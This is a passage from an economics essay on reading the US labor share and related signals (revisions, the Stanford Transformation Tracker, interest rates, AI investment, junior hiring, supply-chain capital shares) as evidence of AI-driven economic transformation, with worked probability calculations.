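In June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay growth in the other direction, cutting its estimates from 3.1 to 2.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and from 6.3 to 3.7 percent for the quarter before. These revisions lowered the estimated labor share for the first quarter from 54.1 to 53.7 percent. Most of the drop came from the revision to the earlier quarter, which lowered the level of pay that first-quarter growth built on. Higher output can't explain the drop, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) had just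 reduced estimated growth in current-dollar GDP from 5.6 to 5.1 percent.

So most of the 0.4-point fall in the headline figure between May and June came from a correction to pay in the previous autumn. By November, after the annual update had revised the data from 2021 onward, the figure for early 2026 was back at about 54.1.

Comparing figures from different release dates can also distort the most recent trend. The labor share fell by about half a point in the third quarter, from a revised figure of about 53.3 percent to the 52.7 percent published in December. Using September's unrevised second-quarter figure of 52.8 percent makes the share seem to have fallen by only 0.1 points and output prices seem to have slipped. Output prices in fact rose at an annual rate of about 2 percent, so falling prices did not cancel the effect of pay falling behind productivity, which lowered the labor share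 that quarter.

The December revision also increases the measured fall over longer periods, from 0.9 to about 1.2 points over the latest year and from 1.5 to about 1.8 points over two years.

### How much the share moves without AI

The labor share would fluctuate from quarter to quarter even if it were measured perfectly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) reports that quarterly changes in the business sector's labor share ranged from +1.8 to −4.9 percent at an annual rate in the five quarters to the third quarter of 2026, which means a rise of about 0.2 points in one quarter and a fall of about 0.7 points in another. The August price and cost figures imply a similar swing in the nonfarm series, from about 54.8 percent at the end of 2024 to 55.4 percent in early 2025 and back to 54.7 percent one quarter later.

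Revisions are nearly as large as these swings. For the second quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised annualized growth in unit labor costs from +1.0 to −2.9 percent, which by itself lowers the labor share by half a percentage point.

Changes over a full year are steadier, but they still vary. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics data for the five quarters to the third quarter of 2026, the labor share's one-year falls ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, or 0.7 to 1.8 percent of the share. It fell further, by about 1.5 points, in the year to the first quarter of 2023, because output prices rose by 5.5 percent and unit labor cost by only 2.7 percent. AI can't have caused that larger fall, since ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the period ended.

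The labor share fell even more as the effects of the pandemic unwound, dropping about 3.5 points from about 58 percent in 2020 to about 54.5 percent in early 2023. It then hardly moved until early 2026. Of the 1.8 points lost in the past two years, about 1.4 were lost in the second and third quarters of 2026.

### The Transformation Tracker's rule

The most developed published rule for deciding when such a movement counts as evidence comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Its Transformation Tracker rates 12 economic indicators, including capital's share of income, as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence that AI is transforming the economy. The rule has six steps.

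1. **Put the indicators on a common footing.** The lab arranges each one so that an increase points towards transformation. It converts each share s to its logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), because a share can't go above 100 percent and a straight trend line eventually would. A capital share of 40 percent becomes −0.41 and one of 47.3 percent becomes −0.11.
2. **Fit a trend to the past.** The lab fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It allows for autocorrelated errors, meaning that a quarter above the line tends to precede another quarter above it. Ignoring this would make long swings look much rarer than they are.
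3. **Allow for errors in the trend itself.** A computer uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history, then fits a new trend to that history. Repeating this many times, a method called bootstrapping, shows how different the trend could have looked by chance.
4. **Simulate the years after 2019 with no further trend.** Each simulation moves randomly around the value that its trend line had reached in 2010. The line is therefore flat from 2010 onwards.
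5. **Compare one-year averages.** The lab sets the average of the latest year of real data against the same average in the simulations, which smooths out single quarters.
6. **Assign a rating.** A value at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations is contradictory evidence. Values from the 80th percentile up to the 95th are mild evidence, those at the 95th or higher are strong evidence, and everything between the 20th and the 80th is neutral.

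On July 1, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two indicators in its tracker as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild, six as neutral and none as contradictory. The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets. The measures of output and productivity growth were all neutral, and the lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An earlier version, called the Takeoff Tracker, had three mild ratings and seven neutral ones because real interest rates were then rated neutral instead of mild.

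The number of mild or strong ratings is less informative than it looks. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20 percent chance of receiving one, so we would expect two or three among the 12 indicators. Six is clearly more than that, but the indicators overlap (three measure the importance of computers and software, and two measure energy use), and some were already rising before 2019.

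### An old trend or a new one?

The capital share indicator gets the highest rating even though, as the lab itself notes, it only "continues its historical upward trend without signs of abatement".

This follows from holding the trend flat after 2010. The lab gives two reasons for doing so. First, some indicators were falling before 2019. If the rule extended their trends downwards, an indicator that merely stopped falling would look like a sign of transformation, so the lab requires it to climb back to a higher level. Second, the lab wants it to count as evidence if an indicator continues an upward trend or keeps the gains it made between 2010 and 2019.

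A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters for the capital share. Using the BLS series as a stand-in for the lab's data, capital's share was about 36 percent in 2000 and 43.4 percent in 2017. A straight line through those two points, in logits, gives these comparisons:

| Capital's share of income | |
|---|---|
| Trend line in 2010, held flat | 40.3% |
| Trend line extended to 2026 | 47.6% |
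| Actual average, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 46.5% |

Capital's share is about 6 points above the flat line and about 1 point below the extended trend. Measured against the extended trend, the rating would drop from strong to neutral, or to borderline contradictory if the simulations had a narrow spread.

The first reason is a good one, but it applies to indicators with a downward trend. The second is harder to accept for the capital share, because economists still dispute how much of its rise since 2000 was caused by information technology. If technology had caused the rise, a continuing rise would mean that the same process was still under way. By early 2023 the capital share was already about 5 points above the flat line, so it would probably have rated as strong evidence before generative AI had any measurable effect on the economy.

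An indicator meant to detect something new should also be tested against the extended trend. If capital's share typically deviates from that trend by 1.5 points, it would have to average about 50 percent over a year to count as strong evidence today. The labor share would then be about 50 percent, down from an average of 53.5 percent in the latest year.

### A worked example

The Tracker's percentiles show how unusual a reading would be if nothing had changed. They don't give a likelihood ratio, or the probability that AI is transforming the economy. Working those out requires some explicit assumptions:

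| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change over four years without AI | −1.7 points | Average pace since 2001 |
| Expected change with substantial AI | −5.6 points | The same trend plus the 3.9 points in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues |
| Standard deviation, in both cases | 1.5 points | A guess |
| Probability of substantial AI beforehand | 14% | Borrowed from a survey of economists |

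The calculation also assumes that actual changes follow a bell curve around the expected change, and that the only two possibilities are substantial AI and no AI.

The 14 percent comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute et al., 2026), a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents were asked which of several scenarios would best match the world in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance and gave 47 percent to a moderate scenario in which AI runs semi-autonomous laboratories and completes five-day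 coding tasks.

Now suppose the labor share falls by 6 points in four years. That is 0.4 points from the change expected with AI, or 0.27 standard deviations, and 4.3 points from the change expected without it, or 2.87 standard deviations. For two bell curves of equal width,

likelihood ratio = exp[(2.87² − 0.27²) / 2] ≈ 59

The fall is 59 times as probable with substantial AI as without it. If the probability of substantial AI was 14 percent before the fall was observed, the odds were 14 to 86, or 0.163. Observing the fall raises the odds to 59 × 0.163 = 9.6, which is a probability of 91 percent.

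For a fall of 4 points, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8, and the probability rises from 14 to 23 percent. For a fall of 2 points, the ratio is about 0.06, and the probability drops to 1 percent. Going from 4 to 6 points changes the conclusion far more than going from 2 to 4, because 4 is about midway between the two expected falls and 6 is well past one of them.

### How fragile the example is

The result for a 6-point fall depends heavily on how well economists can rule out ordinary causes. The table repeats the calculation with two changes, made separately. The first raises the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.5 points. The second keeps it at 1.5 but adds a one-in-five chance, with or without AI, of another shock that lowers the labor share by a further 3 points. Such a shock could come from a jump in energy prices combined with new tariffs, or from another episode like the unwinding of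 the pandemic.

| Fall over four years | Original assumptions | Wider spread | Possible other shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 points | 23% | 17% | 15% |
| 6 points | 91% | 41% | 47% |
| 8 points | more than 99% | 71% | 79% |

Either change cuts the probability after a 6-point fall to less than half. An 8-point fall is much more robust.

Past changes suggest that a standard deviation of 1.5 points is too small. From 2000 to 2013, the share fell by an average of about 2.5 points every four years. From 2013 to 2020 it rose by about 1 point every four years, and from 2020 to 2024 it fell by more than 3 points. These changes typically differ from the assumed −1.7 points by about 2 points, though three averages are hardly enough to estimate a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 6-point fall gives a probability of 62 percent.

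The starting probability matters most when the data are ambiguous. Under the original assumptions, a 4-point fall would move someone who started at 40 percent to 55 percent, and someone who started at 5 percent to 9 percent. A 6-point fall would move them to 98 and 76 percent, so they would agree much more.

The 14 percent is also an imperfect fit, because the survey question was about what AI will be able to do, while the example requires the probability of a particular economic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected GDP to grow by about 3.5 percent a year, compared with growth of 5.4 percent in 2030 in the substantial scenario. If these economists are right about how slowly firms adopt new technology, 14 percent is too high for the calculation. But the survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a great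 deal since then.

The 1 percent after a 2-point fall is the probability of substantial automation as the model describes it. It is not the probability that powerful AI exists, because the example leaves out very capable AI that stays confined to a few tasks and barely moves the labor share.

### Why one year says less

Over four years, the expected falls with and without AI differ by 3.9 points, or 2.6 standard deviations. Spread evenly, the expected fall is 0.4 points a year without AI and 1.4 with it, a gap of about 1 point. If each year's errors are independent, the standard deviation for a single year is half of that for four years, or 0.75 points, so the one-year gap is only 1.3 standard deviations.

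The labor share fell by about 1.2 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Under these assumptions, that raises the probability of substantial AI from 14 percent to a little over 20 percent. Even this increase is probably too large, because nearly all of the fall in the substantial scenario comes after 2027. Even in that scenario, AI should have added far less than a full point to the fall in 2026. Revisions of a few tenths of a point also make the one-year change noisier, and the spring jump in output prices could explain part of the fall without AI.

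One year of data would be enough to reach 91 percent only if the labor share fell by 3.3 points in that year. A fall that large would be improbable under either hypothesis, which usually means that something outside the model has happened. An economist who saw it should first look for a price shock, a recession or a change in the accounts.

### Thresholds for size, speed and persistence

The calculations above suggest some working thresholds for the BLS series. They are derived from rough assumptions and have no official standing.

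| Fall in the labor share | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 points in four years | Treat it as the old trend |
| At least 2 points in two years | Look for the cause in prices, taxes and industry data |
| At least 6 points in four years | Treat it as strong evidence of automation by AI, if it passes the checks below |
| At least 10 points in four years | Assume AI unless there is a clear alternative |

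A 6-point fall would take the labor share from about 54 percent in early 2026 to about 48 percent by early 2030. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would be unmistakable, since its 14.8-point fall is larger than the entire decline since 1960.

The fall should also continue over several years. A price shock or a tariff usually lowers the labor share only once, whereas automation that spreads from firm to firm should lower it repeatedly, and faster in the later years of adoption than in the first. A 6-point fall that includes drops of at least 1 point in three separate years is therefore better evidence than a 6-point fall in a single year.

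Requiring a fall to persist reduces the risk of being misled by revisions. The estimate of the labor share for the third quarter of 2025 was 53.8 percent in March 2026, about 54.3 percent in August and about 53.9 percent in November. A sensible rule would use a four-quarter average and wait until the figures had been through one September update.

Before anyone blames AI for a fall of this size, it should also appear elsewhere:

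- Employees' compensation should fall as a share of gross domestic income.
- The labor share should still fall, though perhaps by less, after economists subtract depreciation and production taxes.
- Output prices should be growing at a normal rate over the period as a whole.
- The share should fall in many of the industries that use AI, and not only among the companies that sell it.

The recent fall doesn't pass. It is 1.8 points in two years, just short of the second threshold, and prices grew at a 7 percent annual rate during one of the quarters in that period. If the share kept falling as fast as it did in the second and third quarters of 2026, the fall would reach the 6-point threshold in early 2028.

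Under the original assumptions, a 6-point threshold would give a false alarm only about 0.2 percent of the time if there is no substantial AI. But it would miss about 60 percent of the cases in which the substantial scenario came true, because the expected fall in that scenario is only 5.6 points. A 4-point threshold would catch 86 percent of those cases but give a false alarm 6 percent of the time, or 18 percent with the wider spread.

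The better threshold depends on the decision. A statistical agency considering a new survey of how firms use AI loses little from a false alarm, so it should act early. A government deciding whether to shift taxes from wages to capital has reason to wait for more evidence.

### Automatic triggers

No government appears to have adopted a policy that takes effect when the labor share crosses a set level. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about six responses to AI, including retraining, a universal basic income and a tax on computing, but as measures to adopt outright rather than once the labor share reaches a threshold. Retraining had the most support, at 71.8 percent. Economists expected it to raise labor force participation by 1 percentage point if AI progressed rapidly, and they gave it a 10 percent chance of adoption.

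The 2026 figures show how a simple trigger could switch on and off within months. Suppose a law had raised unemployment benefits whenever the latest labor share was below 54 percent. The March figure of 53.8 would have triggered the increase. In May, that quarter was revised to 54.4 and the new quarter's figure was 54.1, so the condition was no longer met. It was met again in June, when the figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 53.7. By November, that quarter had been revised back above 54, but the two quarters after it were below.

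A law based on a four-quarter average, calculated once a year after the September update, would have avoided these reversals but responded up to a year later. Averaging also does not identify why the share fell, so a rise in oil prices or tariffs could still trigger the law.

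## Would other signals come sooner?

Several signals would probably move before the national labor share, but most reflect what people expect from AI rather than what it has done to incomes. AI investment has already surged, and fewer young people work in the jobs that AI can do best. Long-term interest rates are only moderately high. If AI automates AI research before most other work, the labor share might give no warning.

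### From capability to national income

The table lists six signals in the order they would most likely move.

| Signal | Why it moves | Reading in 2026 | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on real tasks | Firms can't hand over a task until AI can do it | AI affects about 14% of work, and firms use it for a tenth of that | Tests are narrower than jobs |
| AI investment | Companies build computing capacity before they sell its services | Five companies forecast $755 billion for the year | A bubble |
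| Asset prices | Investors act on what they expect | 30-year real yield of 2.7% in May | Central banks fighting inflation |
| Hiring in exposed jobs | Employers can stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone | Down 3.8% a year since late 2022 for ages 22 to 25 | Changes in remote work |
| Labor shares in single industries | Pay falls first, relative to income, where firms adopt AI first | Productivity gains in information technology, but no clear fall in labor's share | Fees to AI companies move income between industries |
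| National labor share | Enough industries have automated | 52.7% in the third quarter | The old trend, or a price shock |

The signals can appear in different orders. A trader who expects transformative AI can sell bonds before anyone builds a data center, and a company can buy chips for systems that don't work yet.

Korinek and colleagues use the capability figures as their mid-2026 starting point. Such averages can hide the most advanced users. In Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes "a small cohort of power users" whose AI agents finish whole workstreams in hours instead of weeks. Test scores, however, can overstate what AI can do. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, thinks benchmarks may miss much of what a worker does in a day.

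### Real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise sharply if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher return.

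In the simplest models,

real interest rate = ρ + m + g / σ

where ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk of death, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ is how readily people shift spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent, ignoring the risk of death. Growth of 30 percent a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, would raise it to 31 percent. A 10 percent yearly risk of extinction, with no extra growth, would raise it to 13 percent.

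These figures assume that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see a 10 percent chance that in 30 years they will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. A bond that pays a dollar in 30 years is then worth about 10 percent less to them, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by 2.3 points. A widespread conviction that transformative AI is coming can therefore show up in interest rates, but the effect of a small probability is hard to distinguish from the other things that move them.

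The evidence linking real interest rates to growth comes from inflation-linked bonds in four rich countries and from forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. Higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the bond data show only a correlation and that the observations overlap. None of the four countries came close to 30 percent growth, so the data provide little evidence of how rates would behave in an economy growing that fast.

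The 30-year real yield of 2.7 percent is well above its level in 2020 and 2021, when long-term real rates were negative. Halperin thinks AI probably didn't cause most of the rise, since central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) blames tariffs and the Iran war for higher rates.

Economists also disagree about whether rates would rise at all. Maresca (2025) found that expectations alone could push them up well before any breakthrough, because households would compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrived. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper in which Maresca reaches the opposite result. In that model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the return on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares, rises from 6 to over 20 percent. The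 boom would then show up in the return on risky assets, but no market price shows the equity premium directly.

Another objection is that AI could give people a reason to save, because money may be worth more in the future if it can buy things that don't exist yet, such as life-extending treatments. Halperin credits this argument to Philip Trammell and considers it one of the best against his view. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Halperin replies that past growth also brought new goods, yet interest rates still tended to be higher when growth was faster. He adds that people whose incomes grow by 30 percent a year could probably afford the treatments without saving for them. The first reply is weaker than the second, because AI might produce a different mix of new and familiar goods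 than past growth did.

Markets could also be wrong. A trader who bets against 30-year bonds may wait years to be proved right, and could run out of money first. In the 2023 essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that low rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. If Maresca's later model is right, rates could also stay low even though investors expect transformative AI.

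Share prices are harder still to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would eliminate them. Differences between companies may be more informative than the overall market. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that shares in AI companies and their suppliers should rise, while shares in companies that AI could replace should fall. If real rates rose at the same time, AI would be a more convincing explanation than if either change happened alone.

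### What AI investment implies

A company that buys chips presumably expects to earn the money back. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this idea to work out what the largest investors in AI must believe. They add up capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
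|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a percentage of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The percentages are approximate because the companies also invest outside the United States. Even so, the 2026 figure is well above the peak of about 1.5 percent of GDP reached in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. In the model, a company wants x times as much equipment once AI becomes x times as productive. Its spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 then has three parts, which are replacing worn-out equipment in the first year, expanding, and maintaining the larger stock for three more years:

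620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x] = 2,452

The right-hand side is the total spending in billions of dollars, and the solution is x ≈ 2.7. The companies are therefore investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. The 2027 figure is uncertain because none of the companies has published a formal forecast for that year. But if they spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, x would still be about 2.4.

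This is an estimate of what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers turned out to need. Storm argues that AI is in the last stage of a similar bubble, pointing to cash shortages at AI companies, a price war, and strains among private lenders. Wachter and Wachter also note that companies may overinvest if each expects to win most of the market. Calculated for each company, x ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which suggests that some expect to take customers from the others.

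The paper's growth forecasts depend much more on assumptions. The 2.7-fold jump alone adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The highest figure, 58 points, requires two more jumps of the same size, each with a probability of 50 percent. Wachter and Wachter chose that probability to represent maximum uncertainty, rather than inferring it from the spending data. Their model also fixes capital's share of income at one third in both sectors, so it can't be used to predict how the boom would affect the labor share.

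### Young workers in exposed jobs

Companies that start using AI may simply hire fewer beginners. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks this with records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for one in six US workers. The June edition covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in the sample in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It groups occupations by how much of their work AI could affect:

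| Employment growth per year, November 2022 to April 2026 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |

Over the whole period, employment of young workers fell by about 12 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 7 percent in the least exposed. Young software developers and customer service workers were among those whose employment fell. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI, and the lab found no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. This fits the task model, in which AI that helps workers has little effect on labor's share.

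The lab also reviews studies that point to other causes. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. The original study behind the Stanford data, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that the pattern remained after controlling for remote work and interest rates, and after excluding the technology industry. Tucker found that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT's release.

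Evidence from individual firms is also mixed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found similar differences between age groups, but employment trends were the same whether or not firms encouraged workers to use AI. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't. The American result is more direct evidence of an effect, because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing work around AI. But firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

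The Stanford sample is also limited to firms that were in the data for all five years, so if young programmers moved to start-ups, it would count their departures but not their new jobs.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the labor share would barely change. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the sample. This estimate assumes that 38 percent of them were in the most exposed occupations, the same proportion as for all ages, and that those workers earned 60 percent of average pay. If their employment had grown as fast as employment in the least exposed occupations, total pay would be about 0.3 percent higher. That is less than 0.2 percent of national income, and some of that pay may have gone to older colleagues.

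### Following a dollar through the supply chain

An industry can employ almost nobody and still depend on a great deal of human work by its suppliers' employees. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) defines it as the part of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately pays for capital's contribution throughout the supply chain.

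Suppose an economy has two industries, a chip factory and an automated solar farm, and each buys from the other:

| Where $100 of sales goes | Chip factory | Solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $30 | $0 |
| Owners | $20 | $50 |
| The other industry | $50 | $50 |

The solar farm pays no wages, so its ordinary capital share is 100 percent. But half its revenue buys electronic parts from the factory, which does have workers. If c is the network-adjusted capital share of chips and s is that of solar power, then

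c = 0.20 + 0.50s and s = 0.50 + 0.50c

The solution is c = 60 percent and s = 80 percent, so 20 cents of every dollar spent on solar power still go to workers.

If the factory then automates and its wages fall from $30 to $10 while its owners' income rises from $20 to $40, the figure for chips rises to 87 percent and the figure for solar power to 93 percent, even though the solar farm has changed nothing. If the factory's wages fall to zero, both figures reach 100 percent.

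At that point the two industries can make chips and electricity without human work. If they can also make the machines they use, they can build more factories and solar farms and keep growing with no additional workers. This is why the Stanford lab treats a share of 100 percent as the sign of a full self-replication loop. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. With full automation but no other new technology, the economy could double in about a year.

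The measure also corrects the problem with AI fees. When the law firm in the earlier example paid an AI company 10 to replace some of its staff, its own capital share was 44 percent. The network-adjusted share is 49 percent because it includes the part of the fee that went to capital.

As of July 2026, capital's share of income in electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest capital share in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century. So there is no sign yet that machines are close to reproducing themselves. A rise in the highest share wouldn't prove that they were, because income from scarce resources also counts as capital income. An oil field, for example, could reach a high share during an energy crisis. The electronics share is a better signal, though high profits at chip makers could raise it too.

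### If AI research comes first

The usual assumption is that AI spreads through the economy before growth takes off. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if AI instead automates AI research first.

Their starting point is an older model in which AI capability A grows according to

dA/dt = A^φ

where φ measures how much existing capability helps or hinders further progress. If φ is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time capability quadruples, so progress fades. If φ is 1.5, the growth rate doubles each time, and capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ideas that get harder to find push φ down, while AI that does its own research pushes it up.

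*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, extends this to an economy with several kinds of research. Better AI speeds up research on software and chips, which produces better AI. It also raises output, which pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper reports that this happens once AI automates 13 percent of tasks in every sector, and that 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production.

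The labor share would give a warning if automation were spread evenly. In this version of the model, each task keeps a fixed share of spending, so automating 13 percent of human tasks lowers the labor share by 13 percent. Starting from 53 percent, it would fall about 7 points, more than the 6 points suggested earlier as strong evidence.

In one fast-growth scenario, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Automating that 5 percent would lower the labor share by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for a continuation of the earlier trend. Software research employs too few people to move the labor share noticeably. If 50,000 AI researchers earned an average of $500,000 a year, their combined pay would be $25 billion, or about 0.1 percent of US nonfarm business output. Replacing all of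 them would change the labor share by less than an ordinary data revision does. The labor share would fall steeply only later, when the resulting systems spread to other work and the transformation was already under way.

The six-year figure leaves out the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasize. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI automates new tasks quickly enough. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold could take decades to accelerate noticeably.

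Earlier signals could also miss this case. Investment data would show a rush to build more computers, but not a company making much better use of the ones it had. Halperin concedes that if ten people built advanced AI in a basement and told no one, market prices wouldn't move. The most useful information would come from inside AI companies, including how much of their research AI does without human help and whether that is speeding up progress.

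### Telling the causes apart

Because each signal has its own false alarms, the combination matters more than any single reading:

| | Transformative AI | Market power | Recession | Price shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Keeps rising, and customers pay for it | Rises less, as dominant firms limit capacity | Falls | Changes little |
| Long-term real interest rates | Probably rise | Change little | Usually fall | Depend on central banks |
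| Jobs for young workers | Fall mainly in exposed occupations | Show no link to AI exposure | Fall in most occupations | Change little at first |
| Network-adjusted capital share of electronics | Rises towards 100% | Rises if chip makers raise their markups | Falls with profits | Changes little |
| Prices of work that AI can do | Fall | Stay high | Weaken along with other prices | Follow energy and material costs |
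| National labor share | Falls for years | Drifts down | Swings, then recovers | Drops, then stops falling |

Market power is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because AI companies could automate a lot of work and also face little competition. Prices and quantities help distinguish the two. If AI is replacing expensive labor, customers should get more legal advice or software for their money, whereas a company that is only exploiting its market power has reason to sell less and charge more. Firm concentration doesn't help much, since it can rise in both cases.

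An AI bubble would raise investment and the share prices of AI companies but have no lasting effect on the other signals. So far, investment has risen enormously, young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations, and the electronics share hasn't moved. This pattern could fit either the early stages of a transformation or a bubble that happened to coincide with weak graduate hiring.

The labor share can help settle the question later. Investment and bond yields reflect expectations, and hiring data don't show who received the money that employers saved. A firm that stops recruiting graduates might pay its senior staff more, and then labor's share wouldn't fall. The gross labor share is also fairly resistant to a bubble, because an unused data center adds nothing to the income from which the share is calculated. A large and lasting fall would show that income had moved from workers to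 owners, though it would take other evidence to show that AI was the reason.

A large fall in the labor share still wouldn't show that rapid growth would follow. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, includes a scenario in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* in which productivity stalls because demand is too weak to justify building more capacity. Workers tend to spend more of their income than wealthy owners do, so a falling labor share could weaken demand. A large fall without a sustained rise in output growth would mean that AI had changed who gets the income without transforming the economy.
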